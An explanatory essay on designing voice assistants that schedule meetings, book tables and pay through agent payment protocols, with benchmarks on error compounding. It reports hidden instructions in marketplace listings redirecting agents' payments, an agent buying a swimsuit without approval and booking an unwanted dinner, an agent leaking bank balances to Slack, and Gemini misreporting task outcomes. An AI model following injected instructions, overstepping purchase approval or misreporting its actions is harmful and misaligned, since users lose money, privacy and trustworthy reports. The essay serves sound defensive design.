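A language model can read everyone's busy times and name a slot, or it can write down the constraints and leave the search to a program. Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *NATURAL PLAN*, tested how well models name a slot on 1,000 calendar tasks, each with two to seven people and exactly one right answer. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, solved 48.9%. By the end of 2025, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reported 88% for the much smaller GPT-5-mini, and 93.3% when it worked within a system of several agents. At 88%, a model still gets about one meeting in eight wrong, so its choices need to be checked.

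Having the language model write constraints for a search program doesn't reliably improve the results. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with answering directly, using six models on calendar scheduling, trip planning, meeting planning and logic puzzles. Writing a program did worse in about two thirds of the 24 combinations of model and task. Most of the faulty programs contained a wrongly written constraint, such as one that treated a start time as an end time. The search program can't detect this kind of error because it has no other record of what the user wanted. Some models worked out an answer themselves and wrote it into the program instead of leaving the search to find one.

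These results probably understate how well the method would work in an assistant, because the models had to copy every busy time out of a written description. An assistant can get busy times directly from the calendar as data, so the model only has to write the few conditions the user mentioned. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a simple version of this design, in which the model can call `find_free_slot` to search for a time and `check_conflict` to test one.

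Long lists of constraints are another reason to leave the search to code. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 models, without tools, on 1,132 scheduling problems from factories, building projects, hospitals and universities. The best model, GPT-5.5, produced a workable schedule for 55.9% of the problems, and the average was 15.2%. Listing the same constraints in a different order changed how many of them the models broke. Many of these problems have hundreds of constraints, so the scores don't apply to a personal calendar. But the order in which a user mentions two meetings shouldn't affect the answer, and a search program can be written so that it doesn't.

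Code can't decide which of two clashing meetings matters more. *PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated a year of clashes for ten invented office workers. In each of 104 rounds, a model saw five overlapping events and had to accept the one the worker would have chosen. GPT-5 chose wrongly 35% of the time. Even with feedback, its error rate was only 9% lower in the last quarter of the year than in the first. Li and colleagues then trained a model to keep written notes on each worker's priorities, and its error rate was 55% lower than that of the best alternative they tried. These figures are only a rough guide, because GPT-5 is no longer a leading model and real people are less consistent than invented ones. Still, they suggest that an assistant should rank clashing meetings and leave the choice to the user.

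Most requests are best handled by having the model turn the user's words into a few conditions and having code do the rest. Those conditions can still be wrong. In *TCP*, Ding, Yan and colleagues (2025) scattered related time constraints through a conversation about a shared project, and even the strongest models of the time struggled to build a schedule that met them all. *VeriPlan* (2025) describes a useful safeguard, in which the system extracts the constraints from a request and shows them to the user in plain language, and a separate program checks the plan against them. A voice assistant could read the constraints back in a short sentence such as "An hour on Thursday, not over lunch, done by half past one."

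### Scheduling with other people

Early email assistants avoided many of these problems by doing very little. MIT Technology Review's *Is Now a Good Time to Meet Your New Virtual Assistant?* (2015) describes Amy, a program that arranged meetings when someone copied it into an email. It asked for clarification when a venue was unclear. When the writer asked it to remind a colleague to bring a laptop, it refused and suggested that he send the message himself, which was unhelpful but let him know that the reminder hadn't been sent.

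Microsoft's Calendar.help, which Cranshaw and colleagues described in 2017, let users delegate meeting scheduling by email. The system broke common requests into small steps, automated those it could and gave the rest to human workers. A trained human assistant took over unusual requests completely. A voice assistant can divide the work in a similar way, but hand anything unusual back to the user rather than to a worker. Few people would wait for a stranger to finish a spoken request, or want one to read their calendar.

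Another person's calendar is usually private, so the assistant may see only that Priya is busy, not whether she is at the dentist or has blocked out an hour to read. More access would help it judge which events can move, but would also reveal more about her. *ScheduleMe* (Wijerathne, Nimasha and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant in which one agent supervises several others that manage a user's Google Calendar. If agents like these run on a cloud service, the titles, places and guest names they process leave the user's device.

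Priya could instead have her own assistant, and the two assistants could negotiate. In one task from *MASBench* (2026), each agent sees only its own calendar. The agents take turns writing messages that all of them can read, and a neutral agent decides after each round whether they have agreed. The neutral agent can't see any calendar, so it would accept a slot that another agent had misread as free. Time zones are another risk because "15:00 works" means different times to an assistant in London and one in Berlin. Each assistant should include the date and time zone in every proposal and check the final slot against its own calendar.

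Negotiation also leaks information, since every refusal reveals a time when someone is busy. *CalBench* (2026) tests this trade-off between coordination and privacy. Its agents have to reach agreement, disturb existing meetings as little as possible and keep their commitments consistent. People may hold back the reason a time doesn't suit them. In half of the 216 scheduling scenarios in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), the agent learns some constraints only if it asks.

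A calendar can also change while the assistant is working. Suppose it reads Priya's calendar at 10:00 and finds Thursday at 13:00 free. At 10:01 she accepts another meeting for that time, and at 10:02 the user agrees to the slot. The assistant then sends an invitation for a time that is no longer free. Reading times aloud and waiting for a "yes" makes such clashes more likely. Tests like NATURAL PLAN, which give the model a fixed list of busy times, can't detect them. The assistant should read the calendars again just before it writes the event. Priya could still accept something else after that check, so the slot isn't settled until she replies.

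When the user and the assistant edit an event at the same time, one edit can overwrite the other. Suppose the user moves the dinner to 19:30 on a laptop while the assistant is adding a guest. If the assistant then saves its whole copy of the event, it puts the dinner back to 19:15. To prevent this, the assistant can send the version number of the copy it read, and the calendar service can reject the change if the event has a newer version. The assistant then reads the event again and adds the guest to the current copy.

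### Checking the event after writing it

In October 2026, a writer for the French technology site Clubic asked Siri AI and Alexa+ to add an appointment with an address and a reminder one hour before. Both created the event at the right time but left out the reminder without telling him. He found out only when he opened the calendar.

With Alexa+, a further command created a reminder separate from the appointment. The user tried to change the reminder by voice and failed. Correcting it in the app took him five minutes, for a job he thought would take 15 seconds by hand. In iCalendar, by contrast, the reminder is part of the event and moves with it.

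This was one person's trial, and he points out that it doesn't prove the assistants always do this. He also couldn't see why the reminder was missing. The calendar tool may have had no reminder field, like the `create_event` call in the previous section. The language model may have left the reminder out, or the calendar may have ignored it. The user would see the same result in all three cases.

A check has to cover all three causes. Before changing the calendar, the assistant should list every item in the request, including any that the tool can't handle. After saving the event, it should fetch the stored copy by its `UID` and compare it with the list. The next table shows the result for the dinner request if the user had also asked for a reminder.

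| Item | Requested | Stored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 15 January, 19:15 in London | 15 January, 19:15 UTC | Same moment |
| Guest | Priya Shah | `priya.shah@example.com` | Matches her contact entry |
| Place | Harbour Kitchen | Harbour Kitchen | Match |
| Reminder | One hour before | None | Missing |

The list of details to check must come from the user's words. If the assistant compares the stored event only with its own tool call, it can catch a field that the calendar dropped, but not a requested reminder that the language model left out of the call. A language model also has to write the list, and it could leave out the same detail again, so it is probably safer to use a separate model call that hasn't seen the tool call.

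Ordinary code should do the comparison wherever it can. When Zheng and colleagues asked models to check and correct their own trip plans, every model's score fell. Code can convert both times to UTC, match email addresses to contacts and, for a repeating event, compare the actual dates on either side of a clock change.

If something is missing, the assistant can try once to add it to the existing event, since creating the event again could leave the user with two. Bookings have the same problem. If the attempt fails, the assistant should tell the user what is missing: "Dinner is in your calendar and Priya Shah is invited, but I couldn't add the reminder." The writer at Clubic asked for this kind of message.

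The comparison can't detect a wrong assumption. If the assistant took "seven fifteen" to mean the morning, its list and the stored event would both contain 07:15, and every row would match. Only the user can correct that, so the spoken reply still has to include "7:15 in the evening".

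## Booking and paying

The user can usually correct a calendar entry at no cost. A booking is harder to correct because the restaurant and the card company keep their own records and may refuse to change them.

### From search to cancellation

Suppose Harbour Kitchen holds a table for ten minutes while a customer pays, and refunds deposits up to 48 hours before the meal. The dinner booking then goes through these stages.

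| Stage | What happens | Who keeps the record | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The transaction agent looks for a table for four at 19:15 | The orchestrator | Nothing to undo |
| Hold | The restaurant sets a table aside for ten minutes | The restaurant | Let the hold expire |
| Deposit | The restaurant's payment company charges £40 to the user's card | The payment company and the card issuer | Ask for a refund |
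| Confirmation | The restaurant issues reference HK-2093 | The restaurant | Cancel by 19:15 on Wednesday 13 January for a full refund |
| After the deadline | The restaurant keeps the table for the user | The restaurant | Cancel, but lose the £40 |

Mistakes start to cost the user money once the assistant pays a deposit, which can't be recovered after the refund deadline. The assistant should therefore save that deadline with the reference number. The riskiest time is between the deposit and the confirmation, when the user has paid but may not have a table. If the connection fails then, the orchestrator can't tell from its own log whether the booking went through, so it has to check with the restaurant.

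### How well agents choose what to buy

An assistant can pay correctly and still choose the wrong restaurant. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, in which language models act for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives proposals and pays for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music, at the lowest price.

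The researchers scored each purchase by its value to the customer:

U = V × F − P

The score is V × F − P, where V is twice the average price of the items, P is the price paid, and F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. If the items cost $20 on average, the right meal for $18 scores 40 − 18 = 22. The same meal at a restaurant without the live music the customer asked for scores −18. This strict rule suits the dinner request because a table at Luigi's is no use to the user.

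GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total score when the search tool returned only the top three matches. Agents did worse when they had to write their own queries and look through pages of results.

Longer lists of results made the models' choices worse. When the list grew from 3 businesses to 100, the total score fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many were listed.

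The agents also rarely compared offers. Depending on the model and the type of business, they accepted the first proposal 60–100% of the time and seldom chose the third. An assistant like this might pay a £45 deposit to the first restaurant that replies, even if a better one replies two seconds later and requires no deposit.

Bansal and colleagues also had businesses add fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

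These models date from 2024 and 2025 and the market was artificial, so current assistants may well choose better. A developer can reduce the problem with ordinary code that collects offers for a few seconds, removes any that break the user's conditions and sorts the rest by price. The code would prevent the assistant from favouring the fastest reply, but it can't detect a false claim about live music.

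### Giving an assistant permission to pay

The simplest way to let an assistant pay is to store the user's card details and let it enter them on any website. The details don't limit the assistant to one shop or one purchase, so only its own software and the card issuer's usual checks protect the user.

A payment token is safer. It stands in for the card and works only under set conditions. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, uses tokens for purchases made through an AI agent. Agentic Commerce Protocol documentation describes how the agent creates a checkout session with the merchant, updates it, and then completes or cancels it. For the payment, the agent's side sends the card details and a list of limits, called an allowance, to the merchant's payment provider, which returns the token. Following the sample in the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate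 payment*, the allowance for the dinner might look like this:

```json
"allowance": {
  "reason": "one_time",
  "max_amount": 4999,
  "currency": "gbp",
  "checkout_session_id": "cs_dinner",
  "merchant_id": "harbour_kitchen",
  "expires_at": "2027-01-04T12:15:00Z"
}
```

The amount is in pence, and it is 4999 because 5000 would allow a deposit of exactly £50.

OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* makes each token single-use and leaves refunds and chargebacks (payments reversed through the card issuer) to the merchant and its payment provider. An assistant can therefore ask for a refund but can't issue one. Merchants that use the Agentic Commerce Protocol can refuse particular agents or transactions.

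Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, adds signed records of what the user approved. Google announced it in September 2025 with more than 60 supporting firms, including Mastercard and American Express. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes three such records, called mandates, for the user's intent, the shopping cart and the payment. The current version, set out in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies what it may spend. Work on the standard is moving to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys.

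If the user is present, an AP2 purchase goes like this:

1. Harbour Kitchen signs a checkout that includes the £40 deposit.
2. The agent sends the details to a "trusted surface", such as a screen in a wallet app. This part must run on ordinary code, without a language model.
3. The user reads the details and approves them, for example with a fingerprint.
4. The user's wallet checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token.
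5. The restaurant checks that the approved checkout matches its own, using a code calculated from the contents.

Changing the £40 to £400 after step 3 would change the code, and the restaurant would reject the purchase.

The user can also approve a set of limits and leave the agent to buy something later. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to repeat what it expects to buy before the user approves. The merchant and the payment companies then check the finished purchase against the limits. If the merchant is unsure, it can ask the user to come back and confirm.

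The ready-made limits cover shopping better than restaurant bookings:

| Condition in the dinner request | How to express it in AP2 |
|---|---|
| Deposit under £50 | An amount range with a maximum of 4999 pence |
| Not at Luigi's | A list of every restaurant the agent may use, since there is no "anywhere except" limit |
| Four people at 19:15 on 15 January | No direct limit, unless the restaurant gives that exact table its own item number |

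AP2 lets the agent restrict the payment date, but the meal may be on a different date. Developers can define new limits, such as one on party size, but merchants must reject any purchase with a limit they don't recognise, so a new limit would work only at restaurants that support it.

A program could also set a spending limit a hundred times too high by confusing dollars with cents. AP2 defines the amount range in whole cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of `100.50`, and its example of a total budget, `1000.00`, appears to be in dollars.

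Visa's scheme deals mainly with the agent's identity. Under its *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, an agent signs its request to the merchant, who uses the agent's public key to check that the request is genuine and unaltered. According to Visa's launch statement, the request also indicates that the agent intends to look up or buy a specific product.

### What the records can't prove

Suppose the user says "under fifteen pounds" and the recogniser writes "fifty". The restaurant still asks for £40.

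| Method | What it proves | Effect of the misheard limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stored card | The assistant had the card details | The payment goes through |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol token | The payment stayed within the allowance | The payment goes through, because the allowance is £49.99 |
| AP2, user absent | The limits received approval | The payment goes through unless the user notices the £49.99 limit |
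| AP2, user present | This purchase received approval | The user sees £40 and can refuse |
| Visa signature | The request came from a recognised agent and nobody altered it | The signature is valid, so it doesn't reveal the error |

None of these methods checks what the user said. AP2 explicitly leaves out how the agent works out what the user wants. Its signature can prove that someone approved the limit on the screen, but the user may have tapped "approve" without reading it. In a dispute, the mandate would then be evidence that the user agreed to £49.99, even though the mistake was the recogniser's. (A later section covers who has to pay.)

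In one of the two models that AP2 allows, the user gives approval and the company behind the agent then signs the mandate with its own key. The record then proves only that the company says it obtained the user's consent.

AP2 also calls for the user to see the purchase details, so a kitchen speaker without a screen would probably have to send them to the user's phone. The developer can help settle disputes by saving the audio and transcript with each mandate, so that an investigator can compare the approved limit with the spoken one.

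AP2 is more useful against a manipulated agent. It assumes developers can't fully prevent hidden instructions from taking over a language model and treats every agent as a possible attacker. A fake review could still lead the agent to a bad restaurant, but the agent couldn't spend £500 there.

### A swimsuit and an unwanted dinner

Payment limits don't help if a purchase bypasses them. Katherine Bindley's October 2026 article in Mint reports two mistakes that one user, Annica Benning, says an agent from the startup Instinct made. The article gives no explanation from the company.

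Benning had returned a swimsuit and asked the agent to suggest alternatives from the same site. It sent her a link to approve its choice. She says she never approved it, but she received an email confirming that the agent had bought a bikini. She thinks the agent could skip the link because it paid with store credit and the link covered only credit cards. She couldn't cancel the order.

The other mistake happened on a trip to New York. The agent told her it had gone ahead and booked a dinner on a night when she had other plans, which she says the agent knew about. She had it cancel the reservation and ask the restaurant to waive the no-show fee of $50 a head, and the restaurant agreed. Benning says the agent works perfectly 90% of the time.

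If her explanation of the swimsuit purchase is right, the approval check was in the wrong place. A developer should require approval whenever the assistant places an order, so that the check also covers store credit, gift cards and loyalty points. AP2 would probably have stopped this purchase at a participating shop, because the merchant needs a Checkout Mandate before it completes any order.

A payment check is less likely to catch the dinner booking, because the agent may not have paid anything when it booked. The assistant should treat a possible no-show fee as spending, so a table for four with a fee of $50 a head would count as $200. It should also check the user's calendar just before it books, as the orchestrator does for the dinner at Harbour Kitchen.

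### Charging the user only once

Suppose the transaction agent sends a request to pay the deposit and gets no reply. The request may never have arrived, or the payment may have gone through and the reply been lost. Sending the request again could charge the user twice, but giving up could lose the user the table.

The usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that the orchestrator attaches to the request. Adyen, a payment company, explains in its documentation that its system returns the original response if the same key arrives with the same contents. The agent can therefore repeat the request safely. If the same key arrives with different contents, such as a new amount, the system returns an error.

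An idempotency key prevents duplicate charges only if the orchestrator creates it once for each purchase and saves it before the first attempt. If the language model makes a new tool call after a timeout and the software gives that call a new key, the payment company will treat it as another purchase. The same can happen when the assistant stops responding and the user repeats the request. The orchestrator should therefore check for an unfinished or recent booking for the same evening before it starts a new one.

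AP2 has a similar rule for purchases made while the user is absent. An agent can't try a second purchase under the same approval until it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. A lost receipt could leave the agent unable to retry, but that is better than paying two deposits.

The spoken reply needs the same care. The *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (Deng, Ji and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) describes an assistant that records separately whether it has finished a task and whether it has told the user. If the announcement fails, the assistant can repeat it without repeating the booking.

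### Holds and refunds

A hold lets the assistant check the details before the user pays. Deng and colleagues use a similar method, which they call preview-and-commit, in their retail and airline versions. A tool prepares the change and calculates the amount, then the task pauses while the assistant asks the user to approve it. The tool makes the change only if the user agrees.

For the dinner, the assistant would hold the table and then ask: "Harbour Kitchen has a table for four at 7:15 in the evening on Friday the 15th of January. The deposit is £40, refundable until Wednesday evening. Shall I book it?" If the user takes more than ten minutes to answer, the assistant has to get a new hold before paying.

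Card payments can work in two steps as well. The restaurant can reserve £40 on the card, confirm the table and only then collect the money. If the confirmation fails, the restaurant can release the £40 without sending a refund.

After completing a step, the assistant may need to counteract it with a new action, called a compensating action. The right response depends on which step failed.

| Step that failed | Already done | Response |
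|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Table on hold | Offer another card, or release the hold |
| Confirmation | Deposit paid | Ask the restaurant whether the booking exists, and request a refund if it doesn't |
| Calendar entry | Table confirmed | Keep the booking and try the entry again |
| Invitation to Priya | Table confirmed, entry saved | Keep the booking, try again, and tell the user if it still fails |

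A refund may take days to arrive, and the assistant can't take back a message Priya has read. It should therefore leave the steps that are hardest to reverse until last, and invite Priya only after the restaurant has confirmed. Xu and colleagues use "agency closure" to mean checking the real result, correcting any mismatch and telling the user the outcome.

### Stopping an order

In the system from Deng and colleagues, interrupting the assistant stops its voice but not the task. If the user says "Stop" while the assistant is saying "I'm booking Harbour Kitchen now," the booking continues. Cancelling it takes a separate request, which some of the programs that carry out tasks may not support.

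It makes sense for an interruption to stop the assistant's speech without stopping the order, because people interrupt for many reasons. Someone who breaks in to ask about parking doesn't want to lose their restaurant table. But a user who says "stop" and hears the assistant go quiet could easily believe that the order has stopped too.

During a purchase, the assistant should treat "stop" as a request to pause before the next step that costs money, and then say how far it has got, for example, "I've stopped. The table is on hold and I haven't paid." If it has already sent the payment, it should check whether the payment went through before offering to cancel.

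Changes to a request can also get lost. In this hybrid system, the second model doesn't automatically receive the conversation, so the speech model has to write out everything the second model needs, including "not at Luigi's". If the user adds another condition while the search is running, the speech model has to pass that on too.

Deng and colleagues tested their design on 134 in-car tasks. The assistant completed 91.0% of them when the speech model could choose between using tools itself and delegating, 80.6% when it had to delegate everything, and 72.4% when it did all the work. On the 48 tasks with several steps, the speech model completed only 14 alone, compared with 38 when it could choose to delegate. This supports delegating longer jobs such as a restaurant booking. But the developers ran the test themselves, and they don't report how often the assistant stopped a task when the user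 asked it to.

Once the restaurant has confirmed, stopping the task doesn't cancel the booking, so the assistant has to cancel it separately. It should check the refund deadline, tell the user what cancelling will cost, and send the restaurant the reference number. It should wait for the restaurant's reply before deleting the calendar event and telling Priya. If it deleted only the event, the restaurant would still be expecting four people on Friday.

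## How errors combine across the parts

The dinner booking depends on at least five steps: recognising the speech, writing the tool calls, booking the table, updating the calendars and reporting the result. Assume that each step works 97% of the time and that failures are independent, so a failure in one step makes a failure in another no more or less likely. The chance that all five work is then the product of their rates:

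0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.86

About one request in seven goes wrong, even though a developer who tests any single part sees only three failures in a hundred.

| Success rate of each step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 97% | 91% | 86% | 74% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |

### Where the multiplication misleads

Failures are rarely independent. A noisy kitchen can make the recogniser miss both a name and a number, and make the endpoint detector stop too early as well. When several errors affect the same request, fewer requests fail overall. If the five steps, each 97% reliable, always failed together, the chain would work 97% of the time. If no two ever failed together, it would work 85% of the time. Multiplying the five success rates, which assumes independence, gives 86%, so that estimate is close to the worst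 case. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a similar limit for teams of language models, in which a failure is at most n times as likely with n agents as with one.

Clustering improves the average, but it also concentrates the failures on certain users, such as those whose accents the recogniser handles badly.

The multiplication also counts errors that do no harm. A wrong "the" seldom changes what the assistant does, but a lost "not" often does, as the tests by Wang and colleagues showed. Later parts can repair some errors. For example, a language model that receives "a table for for" will probably still enter 4 as the party size.

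Multiplying the parts' success rates misses failures that no single part causes. For example, if an invitation from Priya lacks a time zone, the assistant may book the meeting at the wrong time even though the language model and the calendar tool both pass their own tests.

### Three values in one phone call

Ray and Barres tested how errors add up by running calls in which agents had to fill in two or three database fields, as well as calls with a single value. One wrong field failed the whole call. With three fields, the agents got 75% of the individual fields right. If errors were independent, 0.75³, or 42%, of the calls would have succeeded, but 53% did.

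The gap suggests that the errors clustered. At 75% accuracy, a three-field call contains 0.75 wrong fields on average. Since 47% of the calls failed, each failed call had about 1.6 wrong fields, compared with 1.3 if the errors had been independent. Some calls probably had a difficult voice or several hard values. Ray and Barres also draw a reference line for 77% accuracy on every field. It predicts that 46% of three-field calls will succeed, which is somewhat closer to the observed 53%. They describe this part of their study as formative, so the exact size of the gap deserves little weight.

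They then compared two ways of saving the values. The agents followed the fixed routine of spelling, read-back and correction in both. One version submitted all the fields together, and the other validated each field and let the agent retry a wrong one before moving on.

| Method | Fields right | Calls with every field right |
|---|---|---|
| Submit everything together | 78% | 64% |
| Validate each field and retry errors | 86% | 82% |

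An 8-point improvement in the fields produced an 18-point improvement in the calls, because correcting one field can fix a whole call. The experiment can't separate the effect of validating from the effect of retrying.

A real assistant would probably gain less. The benchmark holds the correct value of every field, while an assistant often has nothing to compare a value with. It can look up "Priya" in the contacts, but only the user knows whether the dinner is for four people or five. A capture rate that sounds tolerable for one value also isn't good enough for a whole booking. The dinner request has six values that matter: party size, date, time, excluded restaurant, guest and deposit limit. If an assistant captured each one correctly 77% of the time and the errors were independent, it would get all six right only 21% of the time. The true figure should be higher, because dates and times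 are easier than most of the fields in the benchmark.

### A misheard value and a loop of retries

One error can also cause the next. *SpeechGym* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an open speech model, Qwen3-Omni-30B, on the same customer-service tasks in speech and in text, using the same tools, databases and success check.

| Share of attempts with each failure | Speech | Text |
|---|---|---|
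| Wrong name, number or other value taken from the user | 32% | 2% |
| Tool error | 42% | 26% |
| Repeating a failing call without recovering | 29% | 18% |

These failures often form a sequence. For example, the model mishears one character of an order number and calls the right tool with the wrong value. The tool returns an error, and the model can repeat the identical call until it has used all 50 steps allowed for the task. In the dinner request, a model that heard "Freya" could call `find_contact`, get no match and keep searching for the same name.

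Mishearing can't be the whole explanation, since the model also got stuck in 18% of the text attempts. Its tendency to repeat itself was fairly easy to change. Fan and colleagues trained it with a small reward for each successful tool call, a small penalty for each failed one, and the usual reward for finishing the task, then tested it on τ-Voice, the benchmark built separately by Ray and colleagues. The share of tasks with such loops fell from 14% to 5%, the share of mishearings the model recovered from rose from 42% to 62%, and overall success rose from 24% to 53%. The trained model also began asking callers to spell names and looking up records by a different detail when the first one failed, although the researchers hadn't directly rewarded either habit.

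These results all come from one model, so the percentages may not apply to a commercial assistant. The method also relies on tools rejecting wrong values, as usually happens with a misheard order number because it matches no order. A misheard deposit limit causes no error, so nothing prompts the assistant to correct it.

### Two parts that disagree about what happened

According to PhoneArena, Google's Gemini reported "Action failed" on Android for alarms and timers that the Clock app had created. Gemini had timed out waiting for the Clock app's confirmation and treated the missing confirmation as a failure. Google acknowledged a "known issue" and suggested switching a Gemini activity setting off and on again.

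The Clock app worked, but Gemini received no confirmation and mistakenly treated that as a failure. PhoneArena's writer, who is openly critical of Google's move to Gemini, also had the opposite problem when Gemini reported adding an event to her calendar and she found nothing there.

An extra alarm is only a nuisance, but a user who is wrongly told that a dinner booking failed may well phone another restaurant and end up with two tables and two deposits. A unique request key prevents the assistant from paying for the same booking twice, but it can't stop the user from booking somewhere else. The assistant must therefore tell the user when it doesn't know whether a booking went through.

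### Permissions that are safe apart

Shane Mac, the head of a startup, had two Grok Bot agents. One, "Personal CFO", had read-only access to his bank accounts, and the other, "Chief of Staff", was linked to his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. Mint reports that an employee alerted him to a team Slack message containing a screenshot of his account balances, the costs of a house project and his recurring payments. Mac says the agent confused chat groups with similar names and "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". He also says the Grok Bot team told him they had fixed the problem.

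The article doesn't explain how the bank data got from the personal side to the work side. Each permission looks reasonable if a developer reviews it separately. An agent with read-only access can't move money, and posting to a work chat is harmless if the agent has nothing private to post. But read-only access doesn't limit where the data can go next, so the two permissions together allowed a leak. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the general point that accidents can arise between parts that each work as designed, so checking every part can't replace checking the system.

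Five connected services form 10 pairs, and 65 form 2,080. (A parent in the same article guesses that managing his three children's activities would involve "maybe like 65 different apps".) Reviewing 2,080 pairs by hand is impractical, so a developer needs rules for types of data, such as one that keeps bank details out of any message to other people unless the user has approved it.

The dinner assistant has a milder version of the same problem. It can read the user's calendar and write to Priya. If it tells her the user isn't free before seven because of a hospital appointment, it discloses something private while using only permissions it was supposed to have. The risk grows when a language model treats text in an incoming email or calendar invitation as an instruction from the user, a weakness that security researchers have studied since at least 2023.

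### What studies of agent teams have measured

Most research on combined errors is about multi-agent systems, in which several language models work together. The best-known classification of their failures is MAST, from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They collected 1,642 traces from seven systems and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. They developed the categories by closely reading 150 traces, and the human annotators agreed well, with a score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a phone agent and its supervisor kept repeating failed logins. This loop was similar to those in SpeechGym, although it didn't involve speech.

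MAST is a useful checklist of failures for a personal assistant, but its figures for how often each failure occurs don't carry over. They come from older models working mostly on coding and mathematics tasks. MAST also covers only agents working for the same user or company, so it applies to the parts within an assistant but not to the assistant's dealings with outside businesses, such as a restaurant.

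In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work for different people and can't see each other's files. In 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they found no case of an agent fetching a document or repeating a query to test another agent's factual claim. In one run, a merchant said an item would be back in stock in 18 days. The shopping agent noticed that this contradicted a warehouse list showing units available, but abandoned the purchase anyway. Agents also lost conditions such as price ceilings when they passed work on, so "under fifty pounds" could disappear between the language model and the transaction agent. The researchers relied heavily on automated tagging and make no claim about how common each failure is.

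*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how much teams amplify errors by comparing a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. It reports an "error amplification" of 17.2 for agents that work separately. This figure estimates how much extra computing work the coordination failures caused. It can't mean 17 times as many failures, because the single agent already failed more than half of the tasks. The last column of the table gives the ratio of failed tasks, calculated from the average success rates.

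| Arrangement | Tasks completed | "Error amplification" | Failed tasks relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Separate agents, results combined at the end | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Agents that discuss with each other | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| A lead agent that checks the others | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| A lead agent plus discussion | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Kim and colleagues estimated the effect on failed tasks at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Once they accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification didn't significantly predict success.

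The results by task type are more relevant to an assistant. On a planning game where each step depends on the one before, every type of team did 39–70% worse than the single agent. On common office tasks with 16 tools, teams ranged from 11% worse to 6% better. Booking a dinner is mostly sequential, so dividing the language model's work among several models is unlikely to help. The comparison put the teams at some disadvantage because they had to share a single agent's computing budget, but an assistant also has little time when a user is waiting.

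The harm an error does depends heavily on where it enters. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) inserted errors into six designs for teams of agents that answered factual questions. An error in the task description that all the agents received lowered accuracy by 16–27 points on average, compared with about 2–4 points for an error that reached only one agent. A misheard request resembles the shared error, because every later part of the assistant works from it. The 2–4 point figure probably understates the harm a single agent's error does in a cascade. In a team, other agents may have the correct information, but a cascade has only one transaction agent, so no other agent can outvote it if it books the wrong day.

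Errors also get harder to find as they pass from one model to the next. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), a series of agents wrote financial analyses, and each one received only the previous agent's text, with no confidence scores or sources. Without any checks, 60.7% of the errors survived to the end. Checking the final text lowered that only to 58.4%, because by then the agents had rewritten the original claims and removed the details needed to test them. A dinner confirmation that says "Your deposit is within the limit" has the same weakness, because it includes neither the limit nor the original audio.

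*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded handovers between an error's origin and its first visible symptom. Typically, one agent got the state of the task wrong and passed the mistake to another, which acted on it. In one of the systems, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence that contradicted the error, but no agent had used it. In 26 of the 95 runs, a second, unrelated fault contributed to the failure, so fixing only the first might not have saved the task.

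Figures like these depend on how the researchers count errors. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined an experiment with three travel agents, one of which had instructions to give the wrong destination. The automatic judge had counted other agents' reports of this mistake as new mistakes. Counting this way can make a team look worse when its members are catching errors.

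### Breaking the chain

Five measures would stop most of the failures described above from spreading. The evidence for them varies, and nobody has tested all five together in a voice assistant.

The assistant can pass uncertainty forward by storing more than a bare value. Confidence scores are unreliable, but the software always knows whether a value came from the user's words or from the model's inference, and it can keep that information at no risk. It can also keep the recogniser's second choice for a number. Part of the record for the dinner might look like this:

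```json
{
  "deposit_below": {"value": 50, "source": "speech",
                    "alternative": 15, "confirmed": false},
  "time_zone":     {"value": "Europe/London", "source": "inferred",
                    "confirmed": false},
  "guest":         {"value": "contact_112", "source": "contacts",
                    "confirmed": true},
  "booking":       {"status": "unknown", "attempts": 1}
}
```

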